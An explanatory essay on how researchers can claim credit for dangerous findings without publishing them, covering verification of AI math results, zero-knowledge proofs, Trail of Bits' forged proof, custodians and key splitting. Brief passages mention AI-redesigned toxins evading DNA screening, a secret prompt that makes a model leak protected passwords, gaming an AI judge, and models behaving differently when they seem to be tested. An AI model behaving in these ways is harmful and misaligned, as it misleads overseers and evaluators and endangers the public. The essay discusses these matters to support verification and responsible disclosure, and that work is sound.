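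These answers are much harder to check than the solution of a cubic. OpenAI translated about 42% of the main results into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Readers depend on human experts for the rest. One day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated a central argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised fourteen more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those he examined had been formally verified. He expected the community to take time to accept the results.

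A computer can confirm that a Lean proof's conclusion follows from its assumptions, but a mathematician still has to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and that nobody had proved it before. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found solutions already in the literature. The website that listed the problems used "open" to mean only that its owner did not know of a solution.

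Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. A correct proof is still correct if the model failed on 3,000 other problems, so OpenAI can claim the theorem without listing them. But someone judging the hidden model needs to know how often it fails and on what. If each family answered one of the 4,000 problems, the model succeeded on about 9% of them. The true rate could be higher, since OpenAI published only the results it considered significant.

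It also matters who chose the problems. Some mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer a journalist's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, those results are like solutions to problems Tartaglia set for himself. They may be true and new, but they are weaker evidence that the model can solve a problem somebody else brings to it.

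A challenge called First Proof was more like Tartaglia's contest. Experts set ten research problems that they had already solved, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how an internal model attempted all ten. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after outside experts had commented, OpenAI thought at least five attempts were probably correct, but one that it had been confident about was wrong. Five out of ten is less impressive than 722, but it is better evidence of what the hidden model could do, because outsiders chose the problems and the public knows about the failures.

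### Asking a trusted examiner

Some results do not yield answers that the public can check. The chemist with the poison catalyst could demonstrate it only by making poison. She could instead show her work to an examiner whom other people trust, and the examiner could tell them whether it is correct.

The examiner's statement has to identify what she examined, or the chemist could show her one document and later reveal another. A hash commitment identifies the document without making it public, because the chemist can open the commitment to the examiner alone. The examiner then follows the recipe in her own laboratory. If it works, she signs a statement that includes the published hash and says how many times she ran the reaction and what she obtained. Readers learn that the sealed recipe works without learning that the catalyst is palladium.

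Outside examiners can vouch only for what they have seen. In 2025 OpenAI reported that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Three former winners independently graded its proofs and gave it 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, OpenAI said that the model had worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without the internet or other tools. The graders could judge the proofs, but to confirm those conditions they would have had to watch the test or run it themselves.

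Watching a demonstration may not be enough. Wood exposed the mistake about N-rays by secretly interfering with Blondlot's apparatus. An examiner of a hidden result needs the same freedom to interfere, for instance by choosing the inputs herself or mixing in samples that should fail.

The examiner also has to be independent. The Decoder notes that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a supposedly independent set of mathematics problems, and that the funding emerged only after an OpenAI model had achieved a record score. The score may have been right, but readers could no longer assume that the examiner was independent of the company. OpenAI also consulted a panel of mathematicians about how to release its 722 manuscripts, but the panel did not endorse the results, and readers should not treat its advice as an examination.

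If a finding is hazardous, every examiner who checks it learns how to cause harm. An examiner may be careless with the recipe, or a thief may target her. Testing in two laboratories would give stronger evidence than testing in one, but the recipe could then leak from either. The chemist would prefer to convince people without showing anyone the recipe.

### Blum's locked boxes

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) defines a zero-knowledge proof as one that conveys no knowledge except that the statement is correct. An early version of the paper appeared in 1985. In 1986, Manuel Blum explained to the International Congress of Mathematicians how a mathematician could use the idea to protect a theorem. *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum, 1987) gives a protocol that needs only boxes, locks and a coin.

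The protocol uses a graph, which is a set of points with lines between some of them. A Hamilton cycle is a route along the lines that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Such a route can be extremely hard to find in a large graph, but it is easy to check. Alice knows a Hamilton cycle in the graph and wants to convince Bob that she does without showing it to him.

Suppose the graph has five points, A to E, and seven lines: AB, BC, CD, DE, EA, AC and BD. Alice's secret route is A–B–C–D–E–A. Bob could find it himself in a graph this small, but the steps of the proof are the same for a graph with thousands of points.

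1. Alice secretly shuffles the points and puts one name in each of five numbered boxes. In this round, box 1 contains D, box 2 A, box 3 E, box 4 C and box 5 B.
2. She prepares another ten boxes, one for each pair of numbered boxes. She puts in a 1 if a line connects the two points and a 0 if it does not. Box 1–3 gets a 1, because D and E have a line between them, and box 1–2 gets a 0.
3. She locks all fifteen boxes and gives them to Bob.
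4. Bob flips a coin to choose one of two requests, and Alice opens the boxes he asks for.

| Bob's request | What Alice opens | What Bob checks | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Show me the graph" | All fifteen boxes | The names and the seven 1s match the public graph | Which lines make up her route |
| "Show me the cycle" | Boxes 2–5, 4–5, 1–4, 1–3 and 2–3 | All five contain a 1 and form a loop through all five numbers | Which point each number stands for |

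If Alice does not know a route, she can prepare for one request but not both. She can lock up the real graph, but then she has no loop to show. She can instead lock up a false graph that contains a loop, but Bob will catch her if he asks to see everything. She therefore has at best an even chance of surviving each round, so her chance of surviving k rounds is at most 1/2ᵏ. This is about one in a thousand after 10 rounds, one in a million after 20 and one in a trillion after 40.

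Alice has to reshuffle the points before every round. If she used the same arrangement twice, Bob could ask for the graph once and the cycle once, and combine the answers to learn her route. With a new shuffle each time, he sees either a scrambled copy of a graph he already has or a loop through meaningless numbers. In practice Alice can replace the boxes with hash commitments, each with its own random number.

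Blum shows that Bob learns nothing from the exchange, because he could have produced all of it without Alice. Bob flips a coin, prepares either the graph or a loop, and then plays the person who makes the request. He keeps the round if the request matches what he prepared. Otherwise he discards it and tries again. On average he needs two attempts for each round he keeps. He could therefore work out just as much from a conversation he made up as from one with Alice.

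This also means that Bob cannot use his record of the conversation to convince Carol, who has no way of knowing that he didn't invent it. This protects Alice from Bob, as Blum's title promises, but it is a serious drawback for a priority claim. Alice would have to repeat the protocol with every referee and every prize committee member. To convince strangers, she needs a proof she can publish once.

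Blum extends the method to any theorem with a proof in a standard logical system. A computer could convert the proof into a form that Alice can split and lock up in the same way. Bob would learn the statement of the theorem, an upper limit on the length of the proof, and that Alice almost certainly knows a proof, but not how she proved it. In principle, a mathematician with a Lean proof could do this today. But she would have to announce the theorem, because Bob cannot check a proof of an unknown statement, so the method does not help if she wants to hide the result itself.

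### Google's hidden circuits

In March 2026 Google Quantum AI used a zero-knowledge proof to support a new result that it did not want to publish in full. The result concerns elliptic curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and many other systems. A user picks a secret number k and computes her public key by adding a fixed point on a curve to itself k times, using a special rule for adding points. Computers can do this quickly, but no ordinary computer can recover k from the public key in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could do so with Shor's algorithm, and a thief who learned k could spend the user's bitcoins.

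Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that a quantum computer with fewer than half a million physical qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, could break elliptic curve cryptography in minutes. Earlier estimates were almost twenty times higher. The group designed two circuits, or sequences of operations, for the attack but withheld them, although it had published its circuits in the past.

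The group's leaders explain why in Babbush and Neven (2026), *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*. They did not want to show criminals how to carry out an attack, but they wanted cryptocurrency owners to know how little time they might have to switch to safer systems. They also worried that estimates without evidence could spread fear and undermine confidence in the currencies.

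The proof covers the most resource-intensive step of the attack, the addition of two points on the curve that Bitcoin uses. Google states that it has each circuit, identified by its SHA-256 hash, and that the circuit stays within certain size limits and adds points correctly on all 9,024 test inputs derived from the circuit itself. The limits apply to the numbers of logical qubits, each built from many physical qubits to correct errors, and Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive operations that flip one bit if two others are both 1.

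| Limit for one point addition | Circuit with fewer qubits | Circuit with fewer gates |
|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits | 1,175 | 1,425 |
| Toffoli gates | 2,700,000 | 2,100,000 |
| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 |

Readers can work out from these limits how many gates and qubits the full attack needs. It requires 28 additions, each with a table lookup that takes another 196,608 Toffoli gates. For the first circuit this gives (2,700,000 + 196,608) × 28, or about 81 million gates, within the announced 90 million. The full attack also needs 16 extra qubits, for a total of 1,191, within the announced 1,200. The zero-knowledge proof does not cover the estimates of half a million physical qubits and a running time of a few minutes, which depend on assumptions about future hardware, such as its error rate.

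Google made the proof with a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that runs a program on a secret input and produces a proof that the program ran correctly. The program is public and the circuit is the secret input. The program does four things:

1. It computes the circuit's hash and publishes it.
2. It uses the circuit's own bytes to generate 9,024 pseudo-random test inputs.
3. It simulates the circuit on every input and checks each answer.
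4. It counts the qubits and gates and checks that they are within the limits.

An ordinary computer can run this simulation because Google restricted the circuits to operations that such a computer can follow. The resulting proof is only a few hundred bytes long, and anyone can check it without seeing the circuit.

The second step replaces Bob's coin by deriving the test inputs from the circuit itself. If Google could choose the inputs freely, it could design a circuit that worked only on those. But changing a single gate changes all the inputs, so the designer cannot know them before finishing the circuit. Cryptographers call this technique the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. Nobody has to ask Google anything, so one published proof can convince everyone who trusts the method.

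Suppose a circuit gives the wrong answer on 1% of possible inputs. It passes one random test with probability 0.99, and all 9,024 with probability

0.99⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 2⁻¹³¹

or about 4 in 10⁴⁰. A circuit that is wrong on 0.1% of inputs passes with probability 0.999⁹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 8,300. That might sound small enough, but a cheat could make harmless changes to the circuit, each of which would produce a new set of inputs, and keep trying until one version passed. She would need about 8,300 attempts on average, which is feasible, whereas 2¹³¹ attempts are not. The test therefore supports the claim that the circuit is right on at least 99% of inputs, but not that it is right on 99.9%. Babbush and colleagues claim only the former, which they say is enough because Shor's algorithm still works if a small share of the additions are wrong.

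The hash also makes the proof a sealed claim, which Google can open later by publishing the circuit. The paper's revised version of April 2026 gives different hashes because Google changed how it computed them. Google says the circuits are identical and keeps the earlier version available, so readers can still check the old hashes.

The proof itself relies on elliptic curves, so a quantum computer of the kind Babbush and colleagues describe could forge such a proof. They call this weakness a practical irony. As with an ageing hash function, a reliable timestamp from before such machines existed would preserve the proof's value.

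### How Trail of Bits forged a proof

About two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published its own proof, which appeared to show a far better circuit, with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates. Google's original verification software accepted it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the company had found mistakes in the program that checks the circuit, rather than making a breakthrough in quantum computing.

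One mistake let a specially prepared file carry out Toffoli gates without the program counting them. The forged circuit used about 6 million, more than twice as many as either of Google's circuits. Another mistake let it erase information, which an ordinary computer can do but a quantum circuit must avoid. The forged circuit added points correctly on the test inputs, but it would not have worked on a quantum computer.

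The virtual machine correctly proved that the program had run on some secret input and accepted it. The proof could not show that the program should have rejected that input. If Google had published the circuit, any expert could have recounted its gates. Because the circuit was secret, outsiders could not check it, and the forged proof was cryptographically indistinguishable from an honest one. An expert would have doubted a count of zero gates, but Trail of Bits could have chosen a more believable number.

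Google corrected the program and evidently used it to make new proofs, since the revised paper lists a different verification key, the string that identifies the program. The forgery should fail verification with the new key. Trail of Bits says that Google's scientific claims are unaffected, and nobody has found anything wrong with the circuits. But the original proofs were poor evidence for those claims once outsiders knew that the same software would accept a forged proof.

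Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs move the need for trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. Readers of Google's paper have to trust a few thousand lines of code, or somebody who has examined them, instead of trusting that its physicists counted their gates honestly. Trail of Bits found the mistakes only because Google had released the program with clear instructions. A claimant who plans to use this method should publish the checking program and invite people to attack it before anything depends on the proof.

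The proof also gives other researchers only part of what a publication normally would. They can confirm the result, but they cannot learn from the circuit or improve it. Trail of Bits points out that the most cited papers usually have clear methods that others can repeat.

### Proofs about machine-learning models

An AI researcher can use the same kind of proof when an ordinary program can check her claim. The simplest case is a model's score on a fixed set of questions. The secret input is the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The program computes their hash, runs the model on the questions, marks the answers and publishes the score. Readers learn that a model with that hash answered, say, 870 of 1,000 questions correctly, and nothing else about it. Cryptographers have been building such proofs for neural networks for several years. The main obstacle is the amount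 of computation needed, because the software has to prove every step of running the model, and large models take so many steps.

The hash would also help when a company tests one version of a model and releases another. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's final o3 model did worse on a benchmark than the preview version the ARC Prize Foundation had tested. If each score had come with a proof and a hash of the weights, readers could have seen that the scores belonged to different models.

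A high score can still mislead, because a file containing only the 1,000 correct answers would also get a perfect score. To rule this out, the researcher should commit to the weights before somebody else chooses the questions. She could instead derive the questions from the hash, as Google derived its inputs from the circuit, but only if a program can write the questions and mark the answers, which is easy for arithmetic but hard for medical advice.

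Random questions are also bad at finding rare failures. If a model behaves dangerously on one prompt in a million, the chance that it passes 9,024 random tests is 0.999999⁹⁰²⁴, or about 99.1%. The proof would be sound, but it would show only that the model is safe on most prompts, not that it is safe from an attacker searching for a dangerous one.

Proving that a failure exists is easier. Suppose a researcher finds a short text that makes a published model reveal passwords it was told to protect. She could prove that she has such a text without releasing it. The program would give the model a random password and her secret text, then check whether the password appeared in the reply. Much like Google's proof, hers would show that she has an object that passes a public test. The method could work well now for such findings, at least with smaller models.

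The proof becomes unreliable when the test requires judgement. If a researcher claims that her text makes a model give correct instructions for a biological weapon, the program that tests her claim needs some way to recognise correct instructions. She could use a second model as the judge, but the proof would show only that the judge approved the reply. She might have searched for a reply that the judge wrongly approves, much as Trail of Bits looked for an input that Google's program wrongly accepted.

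A claim that a training method generalises is even harder to prove. The researcher could prove that one training run on a particular dataset produced a model with a particular score. That would not prove how the method performs on other data or on a model a hundred times larger, because those runs have not happened. She could let other people choose several datasets, then train a model on each and prove the scores. Like Tartaglia's thirty answers, this would be strong evidence that she had a method, but it would not show where the method stops working.

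Zero-knowledge proofs are least useful for showing that a danger is real. A program can check calculations on the data it receives, but it cannot check whether the data came from an experiment. The chemist could prove that her measurements imply a yield of 80% even if she had made them up. An AI researcher could prove that a model answered differently when it seemed to be under test than when it did not. But other people would need to see the prompts, repeat the tests and try others to judge whether this amounts to deception and whether it would happen outside her experiment. Researchers with findings of this kind still need an examiner who has access to the dangerous material.

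## Publishing the finding and placing the dangerous part with a custodian

A researcher whose finding is too dangerous to publish in full can publish a paper that states the finding and summarises the evidence but leaves out whatever would help a reader cause harm. A custodian keeps the missing part and shows it only to applicants it has vetted, an arrangement called managed access. The paper is peer reviewed, dated and cited like any other, so she doesn't have to persuade anyone to accept a sealed envelope or a cryptographic hash as evidence that she deserves credit.

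She does have to find a journal that will print an incomplete paper. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, report that most scientific journals and many funders require authors to share their data and tools openly. They interviewed a group at a US national laboratory that had built a detailed model of epidemics for federal agencies. The group runs the model itself and briefs the agencies on the results. It said that very few journals were willing to publish its work because of this arrangement.

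### Fission papers held until after the war

Early in 1939 Szilard began asking physicists to keep their work on nuclear fission out of the journals. The attempt failed that spring because Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris kept publishing. In 1940 the American physicist Gregory Breit organised a more successful system through the National Research Council in Washington. Editors sent papers on fission to a committee, which could ask authors to let the journal hold their papers back. Authors who agreed still had a date for their claim to priority, because the journal recorded when each manuscript arrived.

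Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, wrote to the *Physical Review* in May 1940 about obtaining atomic energy from the most common isotope of uranium. In January 1941 Glenn Seaborg, Edwin McMillan and two colleagues at Berkeley sent the journal their first report on element 94, later named plutonium, and other reports followed that spring. The authors withheld the entire text of these papers from publication, and the journal held them until 1946, when it printed them with their dates of receipt.

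Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on the elements beyond uranium. The dates of receipt probably did little to help them win it. Both men had spent the war on secret government projects, where influential colleagues learned what they had done, and the public had learned about plutonium from an official report in August 1945. A researcher working alone could not count on such witnesses. The date is more useful to Turner, who had an argument but no experiment, because it shows that he had the idea months before the Berkeley group identified plutonium.

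Readers in 1946 had to take the authors' and editors' word that the printed text matched the manuscript the journal had received. Today authors could remove that doubt by publishing a hash commitment to the manuscript when they submit it.

### The influenza papers that nobody redacted

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made the H5N1 bird flu virus contagious among mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar conclusion through a different experiment. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

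The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed both. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, the board wanted the authors to remove the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Zimmer, in *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*, condensed the advice to "Delete the recipe and the mutations." The board's chair said it did not intend to keep the information from people with a legitimate need to know. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) overstate the board's advice in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, where they write that it recommended against publication.

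The board had in effect proposed managed access without a custodian, and US policy made it hard to set one up. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that a 1985 presidential directive left fundamental research either open or classified. Classifying these papers was impractical because the scientists had done the work in unclassified laboratories. The government could have restricted the details only by invoking export controls. The editors of *Science* said their response would depend on a written government plan for giving the omitted details to responsible scientists who asked for them.

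In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and recommended publishing both, and they appeared in full that spring and summer. The dispute delayed the authors by several months, but they still received the usual credit for publishing in two of the most prestigious journals in science, and far more attention than most virologists get.

Lewis and colleagues warn that a public argument over whether to release a result draws attention to the danger and rewards people who want notoriety or citations. The board became involved only after Fouchier had spoken at a conference and both groups had finished their papers. A custodian would have been more useful if the funder had chosen one before the experiments began.

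Editors have usually ended up publishing such papers in full. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* describes the same outcome for papers on the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus and on synthetic horsepox, and notes that only a minority of life-science journals have written policies on such risks.

### A toxin without its gene sequence

In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers from the California Department of Public Health about what appeared to be an eighth type of botulinum toxin. Existing antitoxins did not seem to work against it, so the researchers left out its gene sequence. Medical Xpress (2013) reports that they consulted the federal government first. The journal waived its rule that authors must make sequences public. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use research* that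 they knew of no earlier life-science paper that had omitted details for security reasons.

The journal planned to add the sequence once someone had developed an antitoxin, according to Scientific American's *Botulism Bioterror Worries Keep Research under Wraps*. Fouchier asked why the researchers had not waited until then to publish. The editors replied that other scientists needed to know about the toxin promptly. By waiting, the Californians would also have risked another laboratory finding the toxin and publishing first.

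Without the sequence or the bacterium, however, few laboratories could develop an antitoxin or check whether one was needed. Lewis and colleagues report that when other laboratories received the bacterium, their results contradicted the original papers. These laboratories found that the toxin resembled a hybrid of two known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. If those results are right, a suitable antitoxin already existed when the journal agreed to wait for one.

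Paul Keim, a microbiologist who had co-written the editorial by Casadevall and colleagues, later commented that "it is unethical to impede research competitors for personal, professional, or commercial motives." Outsiders cannot easily tell whether authors are withholding data out of caution or to keep competitors away. The Californians had acted on federal advice, but they also stood to gain from having the field to themselves. An independent custodian could have given the sequence to two qualified laboratories on the day of publication, resolving both the suspicion and the scientific question much sooner.

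The secrecy lasted about fourteen months, until a team led by the US Food and Drug Administration published the strain's genome in December 2014, in Gonzalez-Escalona, Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues (2014), *Draft Genome Sequence of Bivalent Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060*. The discoverers' genome paper, Dover, Barash and colleagues (2021), *Closed Genome Sequence of Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060 Type Bh*, appeared almost seven years later. It still calls the toxin type H and describes it as the first new type in more than forty years, whereas the FDA team's title calls it a mosaic of types F and A. The Californians therefore published the first papers on the strain, but scientists do not generally agree that they found a new type of toxin, which is the claim others could not check in 2013.

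### Screening software and AI-designed proteins

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports computer tests in which AI redesigned toxic proteins so that the software missed them. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the research team worked confidentially with DNA companies and biosecurity organisations for ten months on ways to test and repair the software. The team waited until companies had widely adopted the repairs before publishing the paper in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

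The authors placed sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation. IBBIS holds the material in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. The material has no fixed release date, but IBBIS can declassify it when the risk subsides. Another organisation will take over if IBBIS cannot continue.

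The twelve authors received full credit for a research article in *Science*. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access. This is the most encouraging of the four cases for a researcher with a hazardous finding, but the authors had advantages. They could announce a fix along with the danger, and one of them was Microsoft's chief scientific officer. A doctoral student who had found a danger with no fix might have had more difficulty with the editors.

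The custodian is also less independent than it could be. Tessa Alexanian, the paper's second author, works at IBBIS, so a critic who wants to check the paper has to apply through an organisation that helped produce it. The committee may be fair, but a journal could still ask for reviewers with no connection to the authors, as it does for the paper itself.

### Who keeps it, who sees it and who pays

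The four cases settled the main questions of custody differently. The influenza column shows the board's original advice, which nobody carried out.

| | Fission papers, 1940–41 | Influenza papers, 2011 | Botulinum papers, 2013 | AI-designed proteins, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the withheld part | The authors and the journal | Not settled | The discoverers | IBBIS |
| Who may see it | Members of the secret war projects | People with a legitimate need to know | Laboratories that obtained the bacterium | Approved applicants |
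| Who decides | A committee of scientists, later the government | Not settled | The discoverers, on federal advice | A committee of biosecurity experts |
| What triggers release | The end of the war | Not settled | An antitoxin | A fall in the risk |

The national laboratories that Carter and Butchello studied already had the computers, lawyers and vetting staff needed to hold such material. But foreign scientists may be reluctant to use a custodian run by the US government. One interviewee added that some researchers might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. A nonprofit may win their trust more easily, but it has to raise its own money.

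Rules about who counts as a legitimate applicant tend to favour people at rich, established universities. The virologist who most needs a withheld sequence may work at a new, little-known institute in a poor country. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees therefore wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person rather than an automated check to make the decision. These measures would help, but rejected applicants would still need somewhere to appeal. The custodian should also publish how many requests it receives and refuses from each country, so that others can check whether it treats applicants fairly.

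Carter and Butchello suggest that custodians vet people more strictly when the material is more dangerous. For the AI tools they discuss, a custodian can run the tool on its own computers and let users send in questions and receive answers. It can accept more people this way, because nobody gets a copy of the tool and staff can see what each person asks. This is enough for someone who wants to use the tool, but a scientist checking whether its inventors made a mistake may need to see the code and data, which requires stricter vetting.

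A custodian that stores many dangerous findings in one place is also an attractive target for thieves. One national laboratory reduces the risk by requiring outsiders to use its most sensitive systems on site, under staff supervision. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, published in August 2026, recommends tiered access with audit trails, which record who opened which file. These records can discourage insiders from stealing files and help investigators trace a leak, but they cannot retrieve a stolen file.

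Running such a programme costs money for as long as the material remains dangerous. A small organisation with material similar to that of Wittmann and colleagues told Carter and Butchello that it expected to spend staff time on every applicant and perhaps pay lawyers to draw up the agreements. Wittmann and colleagues gave IBBIS an endowment to run their programme in perpetuity. If such a programme cost $60,000 a year, an endowment earning 4% above inflation would need $1.5 million. Few university researchers could raise that for one paper, so funders or journals would have to support a custodian that many authors could share. One participant in Carter and Butchello's project proposed that journals run such platforms themselves.

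### Splitting the key among five holders

If the custodian encrypts the file, a thief who takes the disks also needs the key to read it. The custodian can protect the key by dividing it among several people, using a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. With a three-out-of-five rule, any three of the five holders can rebuild the key, but two holders working together learn nothing about it.

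The method relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola but two do not. A computer treats the key as a number S, picks two random numbers a and b, and computes

f(x) = S + ax + bx²

It gives f(1) to the first holder, f(2) to the second and so on, then deletes S, a and b. It does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime number. A real key would need an enormous prime, but 97 is enough for an example. If S = 42, a = 13 and b = 5, then f(3) = 42 + 39 + 45 = 126, which leaves a remainder of 29 after division by 97.

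| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 60 | 88 | 29 | 77 | 38 |

The first three holders recover the key with the formula

S = 3 × f(1) − 3 × f(2) + f(3)

This gives 180 − 264 + 29 = −55, and adding 97 gives 42. Any other three holders can do the same with different multipliers. For the second, third and fourth holders, the calculation is 6 × 88 − 8 × 29 + 3 × 77 = 527, which also leaves a remainder of 42 when divided by 97.

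If only the first two holders meet, they know the numbers 60 and 88. From the formula, they can work out that S is the third share minus 84. The third share could be any of 97 numbers, and each would give a different key, so they know no more about the key than someone with no shares.

The three-out-of-five rule protects against both theft and loss. Suppose that over twenty years each holder has a 5% chance of letting a share leak and a 20% chance of losing it, independently of the others. A single custodian with the whole key would run the same risks. Under the rule, a thief has about a 0.12% chance of getting enough shares to open the file, and the holders have about a 5.8% chance of losing too many to open it. Requiring all five shares would make theft almost impossible but give the holders a 67% chance of being locked out.

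These numbers are too optimistic if one event can affect several holders. Five professors who store their shares with the same cloud company could lose them all in one break-in, and a court could order five holders in one country to hand theirs over. The researcher should choose holders in different institutions and countries and arrange successors for them. Someone also has to keep copies of the encrypted file, because the shares are useless without it.

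Splitting the key controls who can open the file, but not what people do after reading it. Once three holders combine their shares, anyone with access to the reconstructed key can copy it and the file's contents. The holders should therefore combine their shares on a computer with no network connection and let the applicant read the file there. The published paper should include a hash commitment to the file so that the applicant can confirm it is the material the authors withheld.

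### Choosing when to release the material

A file can be encrypted so that others can open it after a delay without anyone's consent. In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner described a puzzle that takes a computer a predictable amount of time to solve. The computer has to square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. The person who sets the puzzle knows a shortcut to the answer and can use it as the key to encrypt the file.

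In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle of about 80 trillion squarings that he expected to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing. A dangerous recipe locked with this puzzle would have come out about fifteen years early. A group of servers can control the release date more reliably by publishing a key on an agreed date, unless enough of their operators collude to release it early.

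Even a time lock that opens exactly on schedule suits a hazardous finding badly, because nobody knows in advance when the finding will be safe to release. A fixed date can work for a software flaw, which the software's maintainers may be able to repair within ninety days. A chemist who sets her poison recipe to open in 2046 has to guess whether there will be an antidote by then. The recipe may even have become more dangerous, because information becomes more hazardous when the technique needed to exploit it gets cheaper, as Lewis and colleagues point out. If she has already given out copies of the locked file, she cannot change the date.

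Tying release to an event is better, but the event has to be a good measure of the danger. The end of the war was easy to recognise, but it did not make knowledge about plutonium harmless, and the government went on classifying much of it. An antitoxin was a more sensible condition for releasing the botulinum sequence. It would have worked better if the journal had named laboratories to test the existing antitoxins and set a date for them to report.

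A researcher could combine the two by fixing dates for review instead of release. Every three years, say, the five holders would ask outside experts whether a defence existed, whether others had already published the missing details and whether the recipe had become easier to use. The recipe would stay secret unless three of the five agreed to release it. The holders might find it easiest to refuse every time, since people would blame them for a disaster but hardly notice an unnecessary delay. They should therefore have to publish their reasons for each refusal.

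The holders also need rules for showing the file to a few people without releasing the recipe to the public. A health ministry facing a poisoning may need the recipe that night and should not have to wait for the next review. A prize committee could send one examiner to check the chemist's claim in a supervised room.

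## What the announcement gives away

Suppose a chemist has sealed her poison recipe, convinced an examiner that it works and left it with a custodian. She still has no credit, because almost nobody knows that she has found anything. Posting a hash of the recipe on a public register doesn't help rivals, but a hiring committee can't reward her for it because they can't tell from the hash what she found. To earn credit she has to say what the hash is about, and each detail she adds makes the result easier for somebody else to find.

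### A ladder of announcements

The table lists five announcements she could make, from the least revealing to the most. Each includes everything in the rows above it.

| What she announces | What she gains | What rivals learn |
|---|---|---|
| The hash alone | A date she can use later, but no credit now | Nothing |
| The topic: "a sealed result on making this poison" | A public stake in the subject | Where to look |
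| That a solution exists: "one catalyst makes it in a single step" | Credit from people who already trust her | That a search can succeed |
| Performance figures: "80% yield at room temperature" | A result that others can cite and compare with their own | Which methods to rule out |
| A proof of the figures | Belief from strangers | The exact claim, and often a way to test their own attempts |

If a researcher names her topic before a rival publishes, people are less likely to suspect her of hedging. But she has to word the topic broadly, since "a sealed result on palladium catalysts" would reveal most of the answer.

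Knowing that a solution exists can change what a rival decides to work on. Suppose he needs two months to search for a one-step method, would certainly find it if it existed, and values success at ten months' work. If he thinks the method has a one in ten chance of existing, the search is worth one month to him on average, which is less than the two it takes, so he does something else. Once he believes the chemist's announcement, the search is worth ten months to him, so he does it.

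Figures in the announcement narrow rivals' search further. If a chemist announces a yield of 80% at room temperature, rivals can rule out every catalyst that needs heat. She can reveal less by giving a vaguer figure, and "more than half" may impress a committee nearly as much as "80%".

### How long Google's circuits stayed hidden

In March 2026 Google's quantum computing group published the computing resources needed for its attack on Bitcoin's cryptography, supported the figures with a zero-knowledge proof, and withheld only the circuits. On 1 June André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, released a complete design that needs similar resources. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) compares his circuits with Google's for point addition, an operation the whole attack performs 28 times.

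| | Google, fewer qubits | Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | Google, fewer gates | Schrottenloher, fewer gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits, one addition | 1,175 | 1,192 | 1,425 | 1,446 |
| Toffoli gates, one addition | 2.7 million | 2.4 million | 2.1 million | 1.9 million |
| Logical qubits, whole attack | 1,191 | 1,208 | 1,441 | 1,462 |
| Toffoli gates, whole attack | 81 million | 72 million | 64 million | 58 million |

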